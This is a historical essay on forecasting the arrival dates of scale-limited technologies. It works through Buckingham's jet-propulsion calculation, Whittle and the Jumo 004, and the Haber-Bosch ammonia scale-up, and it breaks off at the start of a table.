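# Forecasting technologies that were known to be possible but depended on industrial scale

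## The forecasting problem and four technologies that illustrate it

Technology forecasting means predicting what a new machine, material or process will do, when it will appear and how fast people will adopt it. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a survey of the field's methods, dates the modern discipline to 1945, when a committee under the engineer Theodore von Kármán reported to the US Army Air Forces on what wartime research implied for the future.

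When experts agree that a device will work, and somebody has perhaps run a small one on a bench, the forecaster only has to estimate how long it will take to make the device in quantity, not guess at an unknown discovery. That time has varied widely. It was about five years for synthetic ammonia and for enriched uranium, between seven and fourteen for the jet engine, and about thirty for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, a way of printing computer chips.

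### What "known possible" means

A technology is *known possible* when experts accept its working principle, based on theory or a small demonstration, but nobody can yet make it in useful quantities. A *scale constraint* is a lack of plants, materials, skilled labour, suppliers or money, rather than of scientific knowledge, that delays the technology's arrival.

Ammonia is probably the clearest case. In his *Award ceremony speech* for the chemist Carl Bosch's Nobel Prize, Palmær (1931) described a "mighty chasm" between the scientific basis of ammonia synthesis and its industrial use. In *The development of the chemical high pressure method*, Bosch (1932) wrote that before his firm could build a plant, it had to find cheaper hydrogen and nitrogen, a stable catalyst (a substance that speeds up the reaction), and apparatus that could hold hot gas at high pressure. Osmium worked very well as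 a catalyst in the laboratory, but the world's supply was only a few kilograms.

The atomic bomb was in a different situation before 1939 because it still required a discovery. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts that Enrico Fermi's team split uranium nuclei in the laboratory in 1934 but thought it had made new, heavier elements. Physicists and chemists went on misreading such results for four years, until Otto Hahn discovered fission in December 1938. A forecaster in 1937 therefore could not have listed the industrial plants that a bomb would need. After the news of fission came out, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each independently saw within about a week that a chain reaction might be possible.

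A technology can also be delayed by a lack of buyers, even when factories can already make the product. The National Research Council gives the personal computer, the mobile phone and the Internet as examples. Early forecasters misjudged the market for all three because they did not imagine how falling prices and growing networks of users would together make the technology more valuable. Synthetic ammonia already had a market, since farmers were buying nitrogen fertiliser in the form of Chilean saltpetre, so it mainly had to compete on price.

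These borders are blurry in places. Bosch's firm knew that the reaction worked, but it did not know that hot compressed hydrogen destroys carbon steel, and its first two large reaction tubes burst after 80 hours. Gaps like this, in knowledge other than the principle itself, are a large part of what makes the date hard to forecast. Ord distinguishes "insight", where a few talented people make sudden progress, from "grind", where money and labour produce steady progress, but treats the two as ends of a continuum. People can also accept a principle without knowing how much work it will take to apply. Before 1945, governments considering an atomic bomb did not know the order of magnitude of the resources required, or whether the work would take years or decades.

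### The four technologies

A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and expels the hot gas backwards, using part of the energy to turn a turbine that drives the compressor. The British pilot and engineer Frank Whittle applied for a patent in 1930, and Whittle (1945) recalled approaching various firms that year without success. The objection he describes, that the practical difficulties of a gas turbine were too great, was about engineering rather than physics. Builders needed efficient compressors, metals that could survive heat and stress together, and then factories to make both.

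Ammonia synthesis combines nitrogen from the air with hydrogen to make ammonia, which is used in fertilisers and explosives. Fritz Haber took the idea to the German chemical firm BASF in 1908 and demonstrated a working laboratory apparatus to its staff in July 1909. BASF then had to build equipment that would run continuously at about 200 atmospheres and 500°C, when industry had nothing comparable.

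Enriched uranium contains a higher share of the isotope uranium-235 than the natural metal, which is only 0.7% uranium-235. In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists working in Britain, estimated that a bomb would need a pound or two of it, compared with tens of tons in an earlier published estimate. The obstacle was the plants needed to separate the isotopes. According to Ord, isotope separation took about 60% of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, which employed just over 125,000 people at its peak.

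EUV lithography prints circuit patterns on silicon using light with a wavelength of only 13.5 nanometres, which allows finer features than the ultraviolet light chipmakers used before. Hiroo Kinoshita's group at the Japanese telephone company NTT reported the first images in 1986, to a sceptical audience, and by about 1990 American laboratories had printed features smaller than a tenth of a micrometre. Air and glass both absorb this light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use extremely smooth mirrors. It also needs a light source far brighter than any that existed in 1990, and a chain of suppliers that can make these parts repeatedly.

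| Technology | Accepted principle | First demonstration | First production unit | Production in quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 1930 (Whittle's patent application) | April 1937 on a bench; August 1939 in flight | Summer 1942 (Jumo 004 A, a test series) | Late 1944 (Jumo 004 B) |
| Synthetic ammonia | 1908 (Haber's approach to BASF) | July 1909 | September 1913 (Oppau plant) | 1914 |
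| Enriched uranium | Early 1940 (Frisch and Peierls) | Early 1940 (a microscopic sample) | Early 1944 (Y-12 plant, Oak Ridge) | Mid-1945 (enough for one bomb) |
| EUV lithography | About 1990 | 1986 | 2013 (first production machine shipped) | 2018–2019 (chips in volume) |

The first column is the least certain, because no event marks when experts accept that a technology is possible. For EUV, experts accepted this after it had been demonstrated.

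The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission dates Whittle's patent to 1930, while the National Air and Space Museum's *Whittle W.1X Turbojet Engine* dates it to 1932. The most likely explanation is that one is the application date and the other the grant date. Palmær said in his speech that Haber offered BASF his osmium and uranium catalysts in 1908, but Haber didn't find that osmium worked as a catalyst until early 1909.

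The German Jumo 004 was the first jet engine to go into mass production. The Deutsches Museum's *Turbojet engine* dates series production of the test version to summer 1942. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Junkers Jumo 004 Turbojet* dates large-scale production to late 1944 and puts total output at more than 5,000 engines by May 1945. Other counts reach about 8,000. The Deutsches Museum's figure of about 2,400 covers only one underground factory.

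BASF's *Fertilizer out of thin air* dates the first successful operation at Oppau to September 1913. The German patent office, DPMA, reports that the plant was making 40 tons of ammonia a day after one year. Output for 1914 was about 8,700 tons, an average of 24 tons a day, which is consistent with a plant that was still growing. The first unit at Y-12 started up in November 1943 but broke down almost at once, so the table uses "early 1944". The Dutch firm ASML shipped a pre-production EUV machine in 2010, so that entry could arguably be moved three years earlier.

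### What counts as arrival

An *arrival date* is the date of a stated event: first demonstration, first production unit, or production in quantity. A forecast that does not specify the event is close to worthless, because its author can usually find one that matches the predicted date.

If an engineer had watched Whittle's bench run in April 1937 and forecast that the jet engine would arrive in the summer of 1942, the forecast's accuracy would depend on what "arrive" meant. The first jet aircraft, the German He 178, flew on 27 August 1939, so by that measure the forecast would have been almost three years too late. It would have been right to within a few months for the first engine built in series, and more than two years too early for large-scale production.

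Even the date of a first flight can be disputed. The first British jet aircraft officially flew on 15 May 1941, but according to the National Air and Space Museum, it had already made short hops during taxiing tests, using an engine that was not meant for flight.

### How people have forecast such dates

The National Research Council sorts forecasting methods into four families: expert judgement, extrapolation from past data, models, and scenarios. Forecasts for technologies with a scale constraint have mostly come from a narrower set of approaches, several of which mix those families:

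- Performance calculation: work out from known physics whether the new machine could beat the existing one.
- Scale-up by the inventing firm: the company that holds the laboratory process judges how soon a factory can run it.
- Engineering schedule: the people who will do the building add up the tasks and plants that remain.
- Roadmap: an industry publishes a shared document stating which technology it needs by which year.
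- Estimate of a follower: outsiders judge when a second country or firm will reproduce what a first has already built.
- Trend extrapolation: extend a past rate of improvement in cost or performance.
- Reference class: collect comparable past projects and use their outcomes as the forecast.

These methods answer different questions. A performance calculation can show that a machine is worth building and still leave its date almost entirely open. An engineering schedule gives a date, but that date depends on the assumption that somebody will pay. The National Research Council's committee thought no single method was adequate and recommended combining them.

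How far ahead a forecast looks matters as well as its method. The committee calls forecasts of less than five years short-term, five to ten years medium-term, and anything beyond that long-term, and it expects uncertainty to grow as forecasts look further ahead. By these definitions, BASF faced a short-term problem in 1909, while anyone forecasting EUV chips in 1990 faced a very long-term one, though both technologies were known to be possible.

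### Scoring a date

The simplest score is the error in years, which is the date of the event minus the forecast date. A positive error means the event came later than forecast. In the jet example, the error is about −3 years for first flight and a little over +2 years for large-scale production.

A two-year error matters more in a three-year forecast than in a thirty-year one, so a second score divides the error by the horizon, the time between making the forecast and the date it named. The imagined engineer looked about five years ahead, which gives roughly −55% for first flight and +45% for large-scale production. The score cannot fall below −100%, because a forecast must come before the event, but it has no upper limit. If the forecast date has passed and the event still has not happened, we can calculate only a minimum error, which grows every year. Leaving out these cases makes the forecasters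 look more accurate than they were.

Some forecasters also state probabilities, such as a 70% chance by a given year. One outcome cannot show whether 70% was right, but over many such forecasts, about seven in ten of the events should happen by the stated year if the forecaster is well calibrated. The Brier score is a common measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened in time and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25, so a forecaster with a higher average would have done better by answering 50% every time. Forecasters before the 1950s rarely gave probabilities, so forecasts of the older technologies have to be judged mainly by the two error measures.

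A forecast that is conditional on, for example, the project getting top priority for materials fairly tests the forecaster only if that condition was met. Money also complicates the scoring. Ord points out that the Manhattan Project could put more resources into whichever type of bomb was falling behind its timetable. A small forecasting error in such a case partly reflects the budget, not just foresight.

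The National Research Council would go further and judge a forecast by whether it led to better decisions than people would have made without it. That is arguably what matters most, but the historical record is seldom enough to establish what people would otherwise have done, so dates are easier to check.

### Four famous successes

All four technologies worked, which biases any lesson drawn from them. In a sample of successes, everyone who doubted that the technology would eventually arrive was wrong. The sample omits sceptics who correctly doubted a process that its backers later abandoned. It also omits the longest delays, which never ended. The obvious remedy is to add abandoned technologies to the sample.

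According to Ord, all five major powers of the Second World War tried to build an atomic bomb, and only the American programme, with British help, had finished by 1945. Engineers in that programme gave up on using centrifuges to separate uranium, but small teams made them work after the war with fairly minor changes. A forecaster in 1942 could therefore have correctly predicted that centrifuges would work and still been wrong to expect them during the war.

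The sample is also unusual because war influenced the development of three of the four technologies. Governments paid for enriched uranium and mass-produced jet engines because they were fighting, and Bosch said Germany's wartime isolation was part of the reason his firm perfected the ammonia process so quickly. EUV lithography, the only one developed entirely in peacetime, took by far the longest. With only one peacetime case, it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to wartime funding.

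## Calculating whether a new machine can compete: the jet engine

To calculate the performance of an unbuilt machine, a forecaster describes it in enough detail to apply known physics and assumes its parts would be about as good as those already on sale. The forecaster then calculates its fuel use and weight and compares them with those of the machine it would have to replace. An unfavorable result becomes a forecast when someone concludes from it that engineers will not pursue the idea.

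### Buckingham's comparison of 1923

In the early 1920s the US Army's air service requested a calculation of this kind for jet propulsion. Edgar Buckingham, a physicist at the government's Bureau of Standards, completed it in March 1922, and the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the federal body for aviation research, published it the following year as *Jet Propulsion for Airplanes*. Buckingham examined what he considered perhaps the most obvious design. A piston engine drives a piston compressor, the compressor feeds air into a chamber where fuel burns continuously, and the hot gas rushes out through a nozzle. Unlike the engine Whittle later built, this design had no turbine.

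Buckingham worked in four steps:

1. Find the temperature of the air after compression, and the fuel spent on compressing each pound of it.
2. Find the temperature of the burning mixture, and from that the speed of the gas leaving the nozzle.
3. Find how much air and fuel the machine needs to produce one pound of thrust while standing still.
4. Find the useful power at various flying speeds, and divide the fuel by it.

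He assumed 15 pounds of air for each pound of fuel, a compressor that was 85% efficient, a chamber that lost one-tenth of its heat, and an engine that burned half a pound of fuel per horsepower-hour. He compared the jet with the same engine driving a propeller that turned 70% of the engine's power into useful work. The propeller system would burn 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.71 pounds of fuel per hour for each useful horsepower. At 250 miles per hour, his jet would burn 3.01 pounds, a little over four times as much.

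The gap arises because thrust depends on the mass of air thrown backwards multiplied by its speed, while the energy left in that air depends on the square of its speed. Buckingham's jet moved a little air at about a mile per second, where a propeller moves a lot of air slowly, so most of the jet's energy ended up in the wake.

This handicap shrinks as the aircraft goes faster. If *v* is the speed of flight and *c* is the speed of the jet, Buckingham's thrust formula is

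T = T₀ × (1 − (15/16) × v/c)

where T₀ is the thrust at rest, and 15/16 is the share of the jet's mass that comes from outside air rather than from fuel. With *c* near 3,600 miles per hour, the thrust at 250 miles per hour is still about 93% of T₀. The engine burns the same fuel per hour, but useful power is thrust times speed, so the fuel needed per useful horsepower falls almost in proportion to speed. His figures give about ten times the propeller's consumption at 100 miles per hour, five times at 200, four at 250 and three at 350, where his table stops.

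The jet was no lighter either. Below about 250 miles per hour, the engine driving the jet's compressor had to be more powerful than the engine a propeller needed. Buckingham also estimated that the engine and compressor together would weigh at least one and a half times as much as an ordinary aircraft engine of the same power.

He then varied the inputs he trusted least. Cutting the compressor's efficiency from 85% to 75% raised fuel use by only 3 or 4%, and doubling the heat loss raised it by 5%. He thought his fuel figures were probably right to within 20%, and an error of that size could not close a fourfold gap.

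In his summary he limited the verdict to "such flying speeds as are now in prospect", but in his conclusions he was less careful and saw no prospect that a jet of this sort "will ever be of practical value, even for military purposes". He advised against building one until somebody had shown that a "thrust augmenter", a set of ring-shaped guides that would draw extra air into the jet, could reduce its fuel use to a tolerable level.

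### The inputs that changed

In February 1939, staff at NACA's Langley laboratory began to redo Buckingham's calculations for about 500 miles per hour, because propeller aircraft were approaching speeds that he had not thought reasonable. Ellis and Brown report in *NACA Investigation of a Jet-Propulsion System Applicable to Flight* that at this speed the amount of compression made surprisingly little difference to overall efficiency. Buckingham had settled on a piston compressor, the heaviest component of his design, because light rotary compressors could not reach the sevenfold compression that his fuel calculations required. The higher speed therefore changed the result and also made a design with a rotary compressor worth calculating.

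If we extend Buckingham's equations to 500 miles per hour, his jet still burns a little over twice as much fuel as a propeller that stays 70% efficient. The propeller's efficiency would have to fall to roughly 30% for the two to burn the same amount. Propellers do become much less efficient at very high speeds, and research had already suggested this by 1930, as Budrass (2018) notes in *The hun is not always ahead of us in secret weapons*.

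In *Papers From The German Academy Of Aviation Research* (Schelp, Kamm and Zobel, 1943), Helmut Schelp compared a piston engine with a planned BMW turbojet. Unlike Buckingham, he subtracted the drag of each engine's housing from its thrust. The two engines burned the same amount of fuel per unit of net thrust at 828 kilometres per hour (about 515 miles per hour). At about 846 kilometres per hour, the piston engine's net thrust was practically zero. Schelp worked on jets for the German Air Ministry and had reason to favour them, though he argued that his low drag figures gave the piston engine an advantage.

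Compressor efficiency barely affected Buckingham's result, but it is critical in a turbojet, where a turbine in the hot gas has to supply all of the compressor's power. Suppose a perfect turbine could extract 200 units of energy from the gas and a perfect compressor would need 100. If both are 65% efficient, the turbine supplies 130 units and the compressor needs 154, so the engine cannot run. If both are 80% efficient, the turbine supplies 160 units and the compressor needs 125, which leaves 35 for propulsion. Dawson (1991), in *Engines and Innovation*, quotes Whittle's complaint that people assumed the low efficiencies of existing turbines and compressors were inevitable. Whittle expected big improvements, and he saw that flight would help, because the air is cold at altitude and the aircraft's forward speed does some of the compressing.

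Buckingham's calculation did not include turbine materials. The hottest parts of his design were stationary, and he expected to cool them, whereas a turbine blade has to spin in the hot gas under heavy stress. From 1917 General Electric developed turbosuperchargers, which use a turbine in a piston engine's exhaust to pump more air into the engine. Dawson describes an Army officer who kept backing this work while turbines exploded around him. Special alloys eventually made the turbines reliable.

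The Langley staff correctly calculated the speed at which a jet could compete, but they did not build a turbojet. They considered driving the compressor with a gas turbine, but rejected it because it would add a second experimental component to the project, and used an 825-horsepower piston engine instead. When their work ended in April 1943, the machine had only run on the ground.

### Fedden in 1933 and the gas turbine committee of 1940

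Roy Fedden, an engineer at the Bristol Aeroplane Company, based his forecast on experience with piston engines rather than on a calculation. In a 1933 article about the next decade's aircraft engines, which Dawson quotes, he wrote that he did not "anticipate any radical changes" in the four-stroke piston engine then in use. He thought that if a radically different engine did appear, cars would probably adopt it first.

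Dawson calls this prediction wide of the mark. Fedden was wrong about cars, but whether he was wrong about aircraft engines depends on which date counts as the jet's arrival. When the decade ended in 1943, jets had flown, but large-scale production was still about a year away. An air force that had relied on him when ordering engines for those ten years would have made few mistakes, though it would have been badly prepared for the eleventh year.

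The US National Academy of Sciences committee on gas turbines reported on 10 June 1940, nine months after the first German jet flight and eleven months before the first official British one. The committee could hardly have considered the German flight, since according to Dawson even news of the British work did not reach the United States until September 1940. The title of the National Academy of Sciences' *Investigation of possibilities of gas turbine for marine propulsion* (1940) shows that the committee was also studying ships.

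The committee favoured gas turbines for ships. Simpson and Sawyer (1950), in *The Prospects of Gas Turbines in Naval Propulsion*, recount that the Navy requested the study after one of its officers sent in an enthusiastic account of Swiss gas turbines in 1938. After almost two years the committee recommended that the Navy build a gas turbine and test it thoroughly at 1,500°F. The Navy ordered a 3,500-horsepower unit that December.

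The main objection to using gas turbines in aircraft was weight. Existing gas turbines were heavy industrial machines, and some of the people who knew them best doubted they could ever power an aircraft. One was Adolph Meyer, chief engineer of the Swiss manufacturer Brown-Boveri. *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes an American engineer who knew him and recalled that Meyer did not believe a gas turbine could ever be light enough.

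By 1950 Simpson and Sawyer thought that a short-lived gas turbine could weigh two pounds per horsepower or less, compared with 16 for a destroyer's steam plant. Part of the weight saving probably came from accepting a shorter life. They wrote that a life of 500 hours was suitable for an aircraft engine but had until then been unacceptable in ships and locomotives. An expert who assumed that a gas turbine had to last as long as a power station would therefore have overestimated its weight.

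### Alloys, factories and wartime plans

Demonstrating a jet engine cost far less than developing one for mass production. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Hans von Ohain, the German inventor whose engine powered the 1939 flight, got his first engine running in eleven months with three assistants and about $20,000. The magazine dates that run to March 1937, a month before Whittle's. Junkers put the cost of developing the Jumo 004 at 15.2 million marks, or about £1.4 million, but it was negotiating a licence fee with Japan and had an incentive to quote a high figure.

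In Britain, Whittle's small company, Power Jets, lacked the capacity to produce engines, and the established aero-engine makers were busy with piston engines for the war. In 1940 the government gave the job to Rover, a car maker. *Frank Whittle's W2B Turbojet* (Jones, 2013) explains that Whittle found flaws in his production design that May, and that Rover did not receive the general layout of the new version until early 1941. The engine had ten combustion chambers made of a nickel alloy that was difficult to work, and workers had to fasten them together with 1,800 small nuts and bolts. Turbine blades in Nimonic, the heat-resistant alloy that the engine depended on, were not available until May 1942.

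The two firms also fell out. McCutcheon (2025), in *The Rolls-Royce Derwent Mk.1*, writes that Rover made changes that Whittle thought unsound. Jones defends Rover, and names Robert Schlaifer's 1950 history of aircraft engines as one of the few accounts that give it due credit. Rover's engineers secretly began a simpler layout that Rolls-Royce later chose for its Derwent engine. But Rover took almost two years to adopt Whittle's proposal to twist the turbine blades by five degrees, a change that finally gave the engine its designed thrust. Rolls-Royce took over in April 1943 and ran a 100-hour test of the engine that month. According to Rolls-Royce's own handbook, production jets were in action in August 1944.

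The plans had been much more optimistic. In July 1941 Vannevar Bush, who chaired NACA, wrote to General Henry Arnold, the head of the US Army's air forces, that the British apparently planned large production within five months, by December 1941. Sixteen months after December 1941, Rolls-Royce was only just taking over the engine. The delay was therefore more than three times as long as the planned five months, even though the British had already flown a jet when they made the plan.

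German engineers faced a worse shortage of materials. They had no substitute as heat-resistant as Nimonic, which is about half nickel. Budrass reports that they used an alloy with 30% nickel and later one with none, and that turbine blades made from these lasted 25 hours. The Air Ministry could accept this because it had lowered its standards. It had required aircraft engines to run for 100 hours between overhauls, but a 1942 investigation found that Focke-Wulf 190 fighters on the western front survived for an average of 25 hours.

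The ministry decided to mass-produce the Jumo 004 B in May 1943. Junkers built 234 in the second quarter of 1944 and 894 in the third. As it lost bomber contracts, it moved the freed workers to jets. It also relied on a very large number of slave labourers, partly in underground factories whose construction had killed thousands. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force gives a total of just over 5,000 engines, which implies that Junkers made roughly 3,900 in the last seven months of the war, or about 550 a month. Its management calculated that it could reach as many as 5,000 a month by September 1945, but Germany surrendered in May, so the forecast can't be checked.

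German manufacturers together built almost 6,500 jet engines during the war, and British manufacturers built 745. The United States, which started later from Whittle's design, built 296, according to Professional Engineering's summary of a thesis by the historian Hermione Giffard.

Giffard argued in *Making Jet Engines in World War II* (2016) that the German engine was an inferior substitute, and that shortages of metal, fuel and labour pushed the ministry into producing it. Budrass, reviewing the book, thinks this is badly wrong. He notes that the ministry's head of engine development told the meeting in May 1943 that the jet was technically more mature than any piston engine, and that the ministry gave up aviation petrol to supply it with diesel fuel. His evidence that the ministry wanted the engine for its performance is fairly convincing. But he agrees that its blades lasted only 25 hours,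 so the raw totals overstate Germany's lead. If a British engine ran for even the 100 hours of the Rolls-Royce test, it provided as much running time as about four German ones, and Germany's ninefold lead in engines becomes a roughly twofold lead in running hours.

### Were the experts wrong?

*Early Gas Turbines* (Aircraft Engine Historical Society, 2012) states the usual charge that the experts said gas turbines would never power aircraft, and a few dedicated geniuses proved them wrong. *Missed Opportunities* (Negrel, 1989) records that Senate subcommittee hearings at the end of the war identified NACA as the major cause of America's lag in propulsion.

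Not all experts were sceptical. A. A. Griffith of Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment proposed a gas turbine for aircraft in 1926 (Feilden, 2016, *The contributions of Power Jets Ltd to jet propulsion*). Buckingham's calculation also holds up well for the speed and design he assumed. A jet could not compete at 250 miles per hour, and the design that succeeded was not the piston-driven one he analysed. The Army cancelled the Langley project, the closest American counterpart to his design.

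His mistake was that he claimed more than his calculation supported. He predicted that no other method of producing the jet would be appreciably more efficient, and he called the high speed of the jet an "insuperable obstacle". But that obstacle depended on how fast the aircraft flew, and his own figures showed the gap narrowing as speed increased. If he had given even a rough estimate of the speed at which the jet would match the propeller, readers would have known what to watch for. The estimate would have been difficult to make, since even in the 1940s Ellis and Brown could not say how efficient a propeller would be at 570 miles per hour.

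Buckingham stated his forecast both conditionally and unconditionally, so the defence that readers mistook a conditional forecast for an unconditional one is only half right. There is some evidence that people read him closely. In 1926 the NACA engineer Eastman Jacobs took up thrust augmenters, the one line of research that Buckingham had left open, and Dawson thinks the report may have encouraged him.

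NACA failed to check whether the condition still held. In 1935 the world's leading aerodynamicists met in Rome and seriously discussed flying at the speed of sound, but Langley did not begin redoing the calculation until more than three years later. The aircraft designer Willy Messerschmitt saw the problem earlier. In March 1938 he told the German Air Ministry that he had no use for a planned 2,350-horsepower piston engine in his fighters, because rising drag and falling propeller efficiency would waste the extra power.

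Historians disagree about whether the inventors reasoned this way. Edward Constant argued that they turned to the jet because they knew from aerodynamics that propellers would fail at high speed. Dawson finds little evidence for this and thinks the engine's simplicity attracted them. Constant's argument has at least some support in Whittle's case, since Feilden notes that Whittle, in his 1928 thesis as an air force cadet, considered aircraft that would combine very high speed with long range.

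The jet's supporters also made unconditional forecasts. In April 1941 they told Arnold that piston engines would disappear from fighters within ten years and from all aircraft within fifteen. Arnold wrote that October that he was "enthusiastic" but "not super-enthusiastic", having seen too many inventions that were going to revolutionise everything. The forecast for fighters was nearly right, since the leading air forces were ordering jets by 1951, although piston-engined fighters were still in combat in Korea. The broader forecast was wrong, as piston engines still power most light aircraft.

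## Forecasting from laboratory to factory: synthetic ammonia

Buckingham started with a machine and calculated whether it would be worth building. A forecaster can also start with a need, such as an expected shortage of something for which chemists could make a substitute. The date of the shortage sets a deadline for making the substitute, but a forecast that somebody will meet it needs separate evidence that they can.

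### Crookes's wheat forecast of 1898

In his 1898 *Address of the President before the British Association*, the chemist William Crookes predicted that the world would run short of wheat in the 1930s unless chemists learned to fix nitrogen. Fixing nitrogen means turning the inert gas in the air into compounds that plants can use.

Crookes counted 516.5 million people who lived on wheat bread, up from 371 million in 1871. He reviewed each wheat-growing country and judged that together they could add about 100 million acres. At the average yield of 12.7 bushels an acre, that land would produce 1,270 million more bushels a year, just enough to feed the growing population until 1931. After that, farmers would have to grow more on each acre. Crookes calculated that raising the average yield to 20 bushels would take another 12 million tons of Chilean nitrate a year, almost ten times what the world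 was using. Cautious local authorities expected Chile's deposits to last 20 to 30 years at the existing rate of export. At the higher rate, the deposits would last no more than four years, even on a generous estimate of the reserves.

His remedy was to burn nitrogen in an electric arc, which he had demonstrated in 1892. He used a laboratory experiment by the physicist Lord Rayleigh to estimate that a ton of artificial nitrate would take 14,000 kilowatt-hours. With cheap water power from Niagara, a ton would cost at most £5, compared with £7 10s for nitrate from Chile. He expected factory production to cost even less, because "all experience shows" that industrial costs are well below laboratory figures. Later studies of pioneer plants, the first commercial-scale plants to use a given process, have found that early cost estimates are usually too low.

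Crookes's warning was controversial. The Spectator compared it to the economist Stanley Jevons's "sensational predictions" of a coal famine in 1865. Travis (2015), in *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort*, reports that estimates of how long the nitrate reserves would last ranged from two decades to more than a century, and that the highest came from the nitrate industry. According to Fehr (2015), in *Energie für den Krieg*, most experts rejected Crookes's date for when the deposits would run out, but they shared his worry about depending on them and agreed that fixing nitrogen was the answer.

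Those experts were right on both counts. Chile still mines nitrate today. Crookes thought the United States would almost certainly be importing wheat within a generation, but it was still a large exporter in 1931, when farmers around the world had more wheat than they could sell. His prediction of famine is harder to score because it was conditional, and by 1931 chemists had been fixing nitrogen for more than twenty years. The arc process that Crookes favoured went into full commercial production in Norway in October 1907.

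Crookes could not say when this would happen. He called nitrogen fixation "a question of the not-far-distant future", and he based his only date on wheat statistics, which contain no information about furnaces or power stations. He also badly underestimated the scale of the task. He thought Niagara alone could power the production of 12 million tons a year, but by his own figure this would take about 19 million kilowatts of continuous power, roughly four times the capacity of all the power stations at Niagara today.

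### From Haber's apparatus to Oppau

BASF had already tried several other ways of fixing nitrogen when Haber approached it in 1908. Travis recounts that in 1900 the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald offered the firm a method of making ammonia, and that Bosch, then a new employee, showed that it did not work as Ostwald believed. Bosch next studied metal cyanides and nitrides, and BASF built a pilot plant for barium cyanide in 1907 but abandoned it a year later. The firm also developed its own arc furnace, and in 1906 it joined the Norwegian arc venture. It stayed in that venture until 1911, two years after Haber demonstrated his apparatus, so its managers were probably not yet certain that ammonia would succeed.

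The French chemist Henry Le Chatelier was the first to suggest the high-pressure method, but The Chemical Engineer's *Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch* notes that he abandoned it after a particularly violent laboratory explosion.

Haber's apparatus made about 100 grams of ammonia an hour. To scale it up to a factory, Bosch's team worked on the catalyst, the hydrogen supply and the pressure vessels at the same time. Bosch recalled that they tested catalysts in 24 small units day and night for years, eventually carrying out 20,000 tests. They found fairly early that cheap iron-based mixtures worked, and BASF began patenting these in January 1910.

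Hydrogen was the largest cost in making ammonia. The team could run its tests on hydrogen left over from making chlorine, but every known way of producing hydrogen in bulk was too expensive or left too many impurities. They started from water gas, a mixture of hydrogen and carbon monoxide made from coal and steam. At first they separated the hydrogen by cooling the mixture until the other gases liquefied, and later replaced this step with a catalytic process of their own.

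The team expected the pressure vessels to be among the hardest parts and set up a special workshop at once, but it did not foresee the problem that burst its first two large tubes. Hydrogen "seemed harmless", Bosch said, and the team first suspected nitrogen. Bosch had started out as a metallurgist and knew how to study the structure of steel under a microscope, which chemical engineers then rarely did. He found that hydrogen had entered the steel and removed the carbon that made it strong. To solve this, the team put a thin lining of soft steel inside a strong outer jacket and drilled holes in the jacket, so that hydrogen that passed through the lining could escape before it did damage.

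The first vessel of this type dates from March 1911, 20 months after Haber's demonstration. The team hoped its difficulties were over, but gas burners outside the vessels made the jackets so hot that they buckled and cracked. There were several heavy explosions, and repair costs threatened to make the process uneconomic until the team moved the heating inside. The compressors at first ran for no more than half a day without stopping, and any stoppage upset the entire plant for hours. It took years to develop compressors that could run for six months.

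In larger vessels, the reaction produced enough heat to keep itself going, which the team had not dared to assume. A forecaster who had scaled up the small vessel's heating costs would have been too pessimistic.

BASF began building the Oppau plant in 1912. It started the plant on 9 September 1913, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 180 million tons of ammonia thanks to the Haber-Bosch process*. The plant was soon making about 20 tons of ammonia a day, roughly 8,000 times as much as Haber's apparatus.

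Bosch rarely put his views in writing. Altrichter reports in *Carl Bosch* that he preferred to give instructions orally and that few administrative documents survive from his years in charge. But before the war, BASF planned to make 130,000 tons of ammonium sulphate fertiliser a year at Oppau by the end of 1915, which requires about 92 tons of ammonia a day. In January 1916 the plant was making 80 tons a day, 13% less than planned. This error is fairly small, though by then the war had brought subsidies and shortages that the planners had not allowed for.

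### The nitrate promise of 1914

Bosch was much less accurate about demand. In late August 1914, a few weeks into the First World War, he told Haber that he did not expect to expand Oppau much beyond the existing plan. But the British blockade was cutting Germany off from Chilean nitrate, and Fehr reports that by the end of the year the army needed four to six times as much ammunition as expected.

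In September the Prussian War Ministry asked BASF to build plants as quickly as possible to convert ammonia into nitric acid, which the munitions industry had previously made from Chilean nitrate. In November it signed a contract that promised state subsidies and other support. Bosch's part in this became known as the *Salpeterversprechen*, or "saltpetre promise".

Accounts of what Bosch promised differ. DPMA says he told the army command that BASF would completely replace imported saltpetre. BASF says only that he promised to supply it, and heise online describes the arrangement as a purchase guarantee. The historian Reiner Oelsner, whom Altrichter cites, argues that Bosch was mainly an adviser and could not make far-reaching decisions until he became a full board member in 1916. Altrichter considers it unsettled how much the promise changed history. The dates in Fehr's account are a better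 test of forecasting than the promise, because they do not depend on what Bosch said or whether he had the authority to say it.

The first of the new plants were running by February 1915, five months after the ministry's request. BASF could move this fast because Oppau was already making ammonia and its chemists had found a cheap way to do the conversion in the spring before the war. Several other firms, including Bayer and Agfa, built plants using BASF's method. In December 1915 the new plants together reached the target of 4,300 tons of nitrogen a month that the government had set in autumn 1914. Fehr's analysis of German stocks suggests that this was only just in time, since the last reserves of Chilean nitrate would have run out a few months later.

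The broader promise in DPMA's version was not kept. Converting ammonia into nitric acid adds no nitrogen, so the new plants largely moved nitrogen from farms to the army. Germany's total output of fixed nitrogen fell from 119,000 tons a year before the war to 96,000 in 1915, then rose to 184,000 in 1918. Fehr estimates that the country was nevertheless short by about 100,000 tons a year. In some years farmers received only a third of the fertiliser they had used before the war. DPMA states that BASF made over 500,000 tons of ammonia a year, but Fehr's figure for 1918, the peak year, works out at about 114,000 tons. DPMA may have confused ammonia with ammonium sulphate, which weighs about four times as much for the same amount of nitrogen.

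The government also set targets for fixing more nitrogen. Its main alternative to BASF's high-pressure process was the cyanamide process, which combines nitrogen with calcium carbide to make a fertiliser. The figures below are from Fehr, except those in the first row.

| Target | When set | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
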